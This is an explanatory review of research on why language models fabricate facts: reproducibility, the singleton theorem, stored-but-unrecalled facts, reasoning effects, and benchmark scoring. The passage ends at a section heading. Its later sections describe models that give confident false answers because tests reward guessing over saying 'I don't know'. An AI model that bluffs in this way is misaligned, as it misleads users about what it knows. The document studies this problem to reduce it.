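
Deterministic inference could even make a wrong answer harder to notice. If two wrong dates are almost tied at temperature zero, changes in server load may occasionally switch the answer from one to the other, while a deterministic server will return the same one every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), whose subtitle begins "Why Deterministic Inference Kills", opposes deterministic inference altogether, although it explains near-ties the same way Thinking Machines Lab does.

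However, this objection is to temperature zero rather than to reproducibility. A reproducible system can still sample at random if it records the seed. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and all of them matched exactly even though the batches were different. A researcher could use ten seeds to draw ten different answers to a question about a birthday, and someone else with the same setup could reproduce all ten. Both could still examine the spread of answers, which may reveal that the model is guessing.

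Changes of wording are a more serious limit, because reproducibility only applies to identical prompts. A deterministic model can still always answer "1913" to one phrasing of a question and "1931" to another. Ganesh and colleagues found that answers switched between prompts in this way even without random sampling.

A question repeated word for word may not reach the model as the same prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date before the user's question. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs for this reason alone. They had to hold the date constant to avoid attributing these differences to the hardware.

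These guarantees also stop holding when the system changes. Detent's covers one model on one setup, and CoRun's excludes other hardware, kernel versions and number formats. Cooper and colleagues have made the largest part of the calculation identical on three types of Nvidia chip, but no kernel can make a new model reproduce an old model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" points to a model that the company regularly updates, most recently on November 24, 2026. A developer who wants to reproduce last month's answer needs the same model and serving setup, which is possible with a saved copy of an open model but not with a name like "chat-latest".

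## The view that rare facts leave the model only a guess

The second explanation is missing knowledge rather than unstable computation. Many facts appear at most once in the training data and follow no general rule, so a model that answers questions about them can only guess. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala formalized this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that respond to questions and can abstain. The argument holds regardless of the network type or training method, even if every statement in the training data is true.

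### Facts that no pattern predicts

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because anyone who has learned how numbers are ordered can work it out without having seen that pair. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Nothing else in the training data would show whether this is true. Birthdays are also arbitrary, since a million other people's birthdays don't help anyone work out the next person's.

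Pretraining optimises a model for prediction, and a model can be good at predicting text about arbitrary facts and still be bad at stating them. A phone keyboard makes a good prediction when it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because people often type those words next. But if a program used the same predictions to write whole posts about who ate what, nearly all the posts would be false.

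In the 2025 version of the argument, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance alone determines which is correct, independently for each question. A birthday given as a day and month has 365 possible answers, of which 364 are wrong. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response.

### Why singletons show how much is missing

How often a model has to guess depends on how many questions concern facts absent from its training data. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate this from the data themselves. The estimate is the share of singletons, which are statements whose fact appears exactly once in the data.

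To see why this works, suppose someone removes one statement at random from the training data and looks for the same fact in the rest. The fact will be missing only if the removed statement was a singleton. So if 20% of statements are singletons, the removed statement has a 20% chance of containing a fact not found in the rest. The next statement added to the data should have about the same chance of containing a new fact.

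The algebra gives the same result. Let p be the probability that a random statement concerns a particular fact, and let N be the number of statements. Summing over all facts,

expected share of singletons = Σ p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

expected share of future statements with unseen facts = Σ p(1 − p)ᴺ

The two differ by at most 1/N, which is tiny for a large body of text.

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, are used to estimate how much that data leaves out, but a model need not get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof that a model can memorise every answer it has seen in training, including the singletons. The unavoidable errors concern facts that never appeared in the data.

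### From judging answers to producing them

A model that lacks a fact could simply abstain, so the proof also has to show why pretraining leads to guesses. Kalai and colleagues do this by using the model as a judge. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are false ones chosen at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which for birthdays is 1/364, and rejects it otherwise. They then prove that

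rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to answers above the threshold and the total probability of those answers in the training data.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model produces false answers. If the judge accepts a false date, the model has given that date a probability above 1/364. The same date makes up 1/728 of the test questions about that person, because the 364 false dates split half the test equally. The model therefore produces the false date at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

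The other mistake is to reject the true date. The training data give a lot of probability to such true answers, while the model gives each of them no more than 1/364. A calibrated model gives about the same total probability to answers at or below this threshold as the training data do. The true answers take up little of the model's total, so most of the rest has to go to false ones.

Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability and never abstains. Every date falls below the threshold, so the judge rejects all the statements and misclassifies half of them. There are two valid responses, the true date and an abstention, and δ is zero. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997, just above the bound.

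### The theorem and a worked example

Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper, which became Theorem 3 in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, combines the two arguments. For arbitrary facts and any training method, there is at least a 99% chance that

rate of false answers ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The terms are:

- s, the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training statements
- 2/W, a small correction for the two valid responses, where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question
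- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, an allowance for chance, since a different sample of statements would have contained different facts
- δ, the miscalibration term.

If 20 million of 100 million statements about birthdays are singletons, s is 0.200. Subtracting 2/364 (0.0055) and the allowance for chance (0.0146) leaves about 0.180, less the calibration term. That term is zero for a perfectly calibrated base model, so such a model would give a false birthday at least about 18% of the time.

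The table keeps singletons at 20% and assumes perfect calibration. With only 10,000 statements, the allowance for chance is about 0.90, which makes the lower bound on the error rate negative. A negative bound gives no information because an error rate can't be below zero.

| Training statements | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on false answers | Rate that a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
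| 10,000 | 0.903 | None | At most 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | At most 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | At most 0.201 |

The last column comes from the second half of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every answer it has seen. For unseen questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training data and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the share of singletons, so with plenty of data the lower bound is about as high as it could be.

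The 18% is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training data. Einstein's birthday counts far more than an obscure chemist's, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

More training data would not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

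### Why the theorem covers only calibrated base models

The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is lower when the model gives more probability to the training text. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. They show that δ is the rate at which the loss would change as the factor moves away from 1. If δ were not zero, a slight change in the factor would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached the minimum.

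A model can escape the bound by always abstaining. If the training data always contain an answer, this model assigns probability 1 to a response that never appears in the data. This makes δ equal to 1 and the lower bound negative. The model never gives a false answer, but it is a very poor predictor of its training text.

Post-training can move a model in this direction because its aim is no longer only to predict text. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Those results come from multiple-choice questions, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it on birthdays. In a 2025 talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate fabrication. The theorem therefore explains where guesses come from, but explaining why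 assistants still make them requires a separate argument about how developers reward answers.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some researchers make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of fabrication. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a version of this claim with a method that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. They number all the models of some broad kind, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and they number all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 0 to differ from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question.

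The result is stronger if the correct answer to the nth question differs from the answers of the first n models, because every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues infer that real models, which are more limited than the ones in the proof, must also hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program could combine a calculator with a fixed table of questions and answers, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is correct, the program never gives a false answer.

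Both results are correct because they count different outputs as errors. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, so the lookup table hallucinates every time it abstains. If fabrication means stating something false as fact, the table never fabricates. Their proof shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but it doesn't show that a model has to give an answer when it lacks one.

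The proof also does not establish how often errors occur. It uses a ground truth constructed specifically to make the models on the list fail, and infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of infinitely many questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that hallucinations are inevitable but disputes that this matters much in practice.

The lookup table avoids fabrication, but it can't do most of what people use language models for. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore reduce fabrication by narrowing what a model will answer, and the practical question is how many correct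 answers would be lost.

### Early evidence that rarity matters

Researchers had linked errors to rare facts before the theorem appeared. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count was rough, because when the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

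People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, so these questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the first model more accurate. Accuracy barely changed on questions with few relevant documents, since the first model already did badly on them.

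Other early studies found the same pattern. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were most accurate on popular subjects, less accurate on less popular ones and least accurate on obscure ones. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects. These results fit the theorem, but none of the studies measured singletons or calibration.

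### A controlled test of the theorem

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of singletons directly by changing how often true records were repeated in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records. As singletons rose from 0% to 100% of the training data, fabrications rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50% of the output.

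The 50% figure is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly, because the exact relationship varied with the type of model and data. Their results support the predicted direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

They then trained four small language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Singletons made up between 15.5% and 99.8% of the training data. Again, the models fabricated less when the data contained fewer singletons.

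The theorem also implies that a model can fabricate less if it becomes less calibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each during the last third of training, with singletons at about 28%. The smallest T5 model became less calibrated, and its fabrication rate fell by roughly 40%. Late repetition increased fabrication in the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chat assistants. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%.

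These rates describe biographies that the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. A model can lower its rate by writing more often about people it has learned well, which doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. When the researchers prompted the T5 model for specific facts, its error rate fell slightly after the repetition and then stayed about level. With ordinary training, the error rate kept falling, although the model still fabricated more in its free writing.

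### Fabricated references as a measure of recall

Smith and colleagues provide broader evidence from 38 recent models. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy and climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. References make a convenient test because a program can check each one against public databases. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

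A service called SourceVerify scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Because the lead researcher co-founded SourceVerify, the other four team members compared its verdicts with human judgements, excluding the lead researcher's ratings. The verdicts matched the human judgements 94.4% of the time. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real publication, and it never accepted an invented one.

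Sixteen of the models had known sizes and used all their parameters for every token. For these, Smith and colleagues fitted the curve

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic. The curve is S-shaped, so quality is nearly flat for very small models, rises through the middle range and levels off near the top. If a model scores 0.50 on a topic, the curve predicts 0.81 for a model ten times as large, but only 0.61 for the same model on a topic with ten times as many publications. Matching the effect of a tenfold increase in model size would take about 1,600 times as many publications.

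The curve explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of publications adds another 18%. Much of the remainder probably reflects differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 8B are the same size, but their average scores were 0.32 and 0.05. Of all 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more publications, although for some the link was very weak.

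| Model | Parameters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.85 |

The smallest models often filled in a template. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Models in the middle range often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong.

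Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This supports the link with frequency independently of the topic counts, since other texts mention highly cited papers more often.

Even the best model was much weaker on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far beyond the 405 billion parameters of the largest model used to fit the curve.

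The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research, as a proxy for frequency. A larger number can mean that the training data repeat the same papers more often, or just that there are more papers to choose from. OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change but only 32 on school dropout in rural areas. A model asked for ten references on the second topic has to name nearly a third of those works or include others from outside the list, which would be difficult even if every paper were equally well known.

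The theorem also gives no reason to expect models to fabricate references. Kalai and Vempala pointed out in 2023 that researchers publicise their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on CVs, university web pages and several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be to blame instead, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text.

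The effect of model size supports this suggestion. The theorem does not include the number of parameters, because even the largest model cannot recall an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training data. But if Llama 3.1 8B and 405B learned from similar data, as models in the same family usually do, then many of the papers that only the larger one recalled were available to both. Smith and colleagues propose that the smaller model stores too many facts in too little space, so it loses the rare ones to interference from the others. Alternatively, models may store many rare facts but fail to retrieve them, and there is now direct evidence for this.

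## The view that the facts are stored but not reached

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have learned the fact in training, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a way to separate them and found that the leading models of the time had stored nearly all the facts in their test. They concluded that most of the remaining errors were failures of recall. If this holds more widely, developers may not need more training data to correct many of the errors usually blamed on missing knowledge.

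### Testing for a stored fact

One of their example facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers give it the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue. The model learned by predicting the next token in similar texts, so a correct continuation suggests that it stored the fact. Assistants sometimes continue a passage in another reasonable way, so a second task replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The researchers say a model "encodes" a fact if it passes either task.

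The researchers then ask about the fact without showing the passage. A direct question follows the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and a reverse question inverts it ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). Each question comes in two wordings, and the researchers count a model as knowing the fact only if it passes all four.

The model answers every question eight times at a temperature of 1. It passes if

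correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers) > 0.5

The formula leaves out the few answers that were only partly right or that a grader could not judge. The full test covered 2,150 facts and 13 models, with and without reasoning, and produced more than 4 million answers. The researchers always measured encoding without reasoning, so that a model had less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

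### What the strongest models store and recall

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% | 57% |

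The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Failed recall accounts for about 87% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not know even with reasoning, but only about a third of those that the small Gemma 3 4B did not know.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning, a gap of about 21 points, compared with 5 points for encoding. Earlier studies, such as Kandpal and colleagues', had shown that models answer less accurately about rare facts, but had not tested whether the models had stored those facts. Small models in the new test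 encoded far fewer rare facts than popular ones, so missing knowledge may well have been the main problem for older models.

The scoring rules exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each task and question, it would be counted as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%, even though the questions were no harder than the tasks. In practice, the effect is smaller because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. The 26-point difference for Gemini 3 Pro still overstates how much harder recall is, and the same rules widen the recall gap between popular and rare facts.

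### Reversed questions

Reverse questions caused many of the failures. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 83% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Berglund and colleagues described this problem, known as the reversal curse, in 2024, after finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not give A when asked about B. One explanation is that a model stores the link in only one direction.

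Calderon and colleagues tested that explanation with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Reverse questions were no longer harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct ones. The researchers conclude that the models store the link in both directions but can't always use it to produce an answer.

The result is stronger evidence that the fact is stored than that the link works in both directions. With "Oasis" among the options, a model can check whether Oasis goes with the Boardwalk, the direction of the original text, without having to recall Oasis from the Boardwalk unaided.

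### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The passage in the encoding test might help a model guess a fact that it never stored. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, gives the band's city, the year it formed and three of its members before the model has to name the bassist. The researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts when tested with the same passages, so the answers were not obvious from the text alone, but a stronger model can infer more from the same clues. A better control would use passages about events that happened after a model's training ended, since the model could only complete those correctly by guessing.

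In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer, and let them finish it. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate.

The first token also narrows the possible answers. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. For the Olympics, the wrong start might be "L", as in London. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should be equally confident after either start.

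This test covered four models and used questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely choices. The models were more confident after the correct start in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored something about the answers, but the preference is too small to show that most of the corrected errors involved stored facts. The models also rarely found the correct start by themselves. When Llama 3.1 8B tried many possible first characters, it was usually more confident in its original wrong answer than in the correct one.

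### Why reasoning can help with one-step facts

Reasoning has an obvious use in mathematics, where each step leads to the next, but recalling where Oasis first played takes only one step. Calderon and colleagues consider three ways in which reasoning might still help:

- **More varied answers.** Reasoning could lead the model to try more answers, so that at least one of eight is more likely to be right.
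- **Inference.** The model could work out the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis formed in Manchester and that new bands played at the Boardwalk.
- **Easier recall.** Reasoning could bring up related material that helps the model produce the stored fact.

More variety in a model's answers would raise the chance that at least one is right, but it would not make the model right nearly every time. Most of the models trained to reason became right more consistently, which is evidence against variety as the main cause. The Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only told to think step by step. They more often gave at least one right answer, but three of them became less consistent.

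Reasoning also helped much more with encoded facts. Models trained to reason used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning makes stored facts easier to recall, rather than letting the model infer them, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

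Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning can be switched off. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions built from templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra calculation the model does for each additional token. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

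The content of the reasoning also affects the answer. When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from that list, without the statement that named the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

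### How reasoning can add fabrications

Because the model generates these related facts itself, some of them may be false. Gekhman and colleagues gave the same model access to web search and had it check the facts in up to 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, but only 26.4% were when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

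Concern about reasoning and fabrication grew in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released test results for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 fabricated answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. It was also more accurate, at 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims, both right and wrong. If the percentages are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 63%, and about 36% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 is also a reasoning model.

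*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same models with reasoning on and off. On a set of trivia questions, reasoning changed 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. Some of these changes may be the ordinary variation between a model's answers to the same question. When an answer went from right to wrong, the reasoning often contained expressions of doubt such as "Hmm, not sure".

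Reasoning for longer can have a different effect from reasoning at all. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models and told most of them to answer only if they were sure. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, and it increased fabrication in several. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined to answer after shorter reasoning. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers after longer reasoning, but 93% of the false answers that disappeared were replaced by abstentions rather than correct answers. Longer reasoning therefore mostly changed whether these models answered, rather than what they could recall.

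Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", for which there is no fact to recall. They report that reasoning models fabricated more than others, but the results are mixed. When asked what the terms meant, gpt-oss-20b gave an explanation 55% of the time after brief reasoning and 41% after moderate reasoning, counting only the answers it finished. The rate was 9% for Qwen 3 8B, which the researchers grouped with the non-reasoning models, but 87% for Gemma 3 12B. Differences in training could explain this spread just as well as reasoning could. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also treats the effect of reasoning on fabrication as unsettled, partly because complete post-training seems to reduce fabrication while partial versions tend to increase it.

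### Facts that reasoning cannot recover

A model generates its reasoning from the question and its own parameters. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning therefore can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, if the parameters contain none. Reasoning may still lead the model to give a date.

A training experiment shows a similar limit. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer without reasoning by rewarding correct answers, then tested them on facts that were not in this training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the Natural Questions dataset rose from 30% to 46%. The training could not have taught the model these facts, so it must have improved access to what the model already had. On SimpleQA, where the model was rarely right before the training, accuracy went from 5.4% to 4.7%.

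Yang and colleagues also found that the original models could usually produce the recovered answers at least once in 256 attempts. That alone would not prove that the models had stored them, because a model choosing birthdays at random would give the right date at least once in 256 attempts about half the time. The 16-point improvement in single answers is stronger evidence, because luck does not explain it.

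These results are compatible with the singleton theorem because the theorem concerns facts that never appeared in the training data. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that probably did appear there, and they warn that their results may not apply outside Wikipedia. Even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is about a fairly prominent subject, and other websites often copy its text. A model could encode 98% of such facts and still have no information about a little-known chemist's birthday. The theorem also allows a model to store a fact that appeared only once in its training data, so failed recall could add errors beyond the theorem's minimum.

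Neither result establishes what share of everyday errors comes from failed recall rather than missing facts, and that share depends on what people ask. Better recall could help a great deal with questions about well-documented subjects, but for private or barely recorded details, the model would need to abstain or consult an outside source.

### Why rewording had no average effect

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more natural versions of the same questions, and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. This seems to conflict with Ganesh and colleagues' finding that GPT-NeoX, an older model, changed its choice on about half of a set of medical questions when the prompt changed.

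The two studies measured different things. The 104 tests compared how many questions a model passed in each wording, not whether it passed the same ones. If rewording made a model fail 200 questions it had passed and pass 200 it had failed, the totals would be identical. Calderon and colleagues also scored each question on eight answers together, which hides much of the variation between single answers.

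Their definition of knowledge is sensitive to such changes, because a fact that a model recalls in one wording but not the other counts as a failure of recall. A user may therefore be able to get some of the facts in the "encoded but not known" column from the model by rephrasing the question.

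## The view that models are trained to guess

Missing facts and failed recall explain why a model has no correct answer to give, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know". In the second half of their 2025 argument, Kalai and colleagues say that post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. These tests are like exams that take off no marks for mistakes, where a student should never leave a question blank.

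### Why guessing wins

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

Guessing never lowers the expected score, and it raises it whenever p is above zero. Suppose a test asks for 3,650 birthdays about which a model has no information. If the model guessed every time, it would earn about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements. Always abstaining would avoid the false statements but earn no points.

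Two small OpenAI models show the same effect on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made nearly four times as many errors. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score on the ordinary test had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

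Test scores can influence a model indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data and methods. The effect is more direct when the same scoring rule is the reward in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same score as an error.

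### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is in ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

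The tenth was WildBench, in which language models rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly fabricated answer. Language models also grade some of the other tests, and they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards bluffing.

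The survey is good evidence about the leaderboards of 2025, but ten benchmarks are a small sample, and several don't test factual knowledge. One tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, a task where abstaining would make little sense. The survey also can't show how developers score models in their private tests.

### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

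p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what a model with 60% confidence should do.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.75, the calculation is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The text of the 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

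India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. The new element is telling the model how large the penalty is, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that rarely guesses may score higher under one scoring rule and a model that often guesses may score higher under another, but neither can adapt to the rule in use. With an open rubric, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

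Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these rules to well-known benchmarks rather than create more tests for fabrication. A separate test has little influence if a model that guesses still scores highest on all the others.

### What happens when models know the penalty

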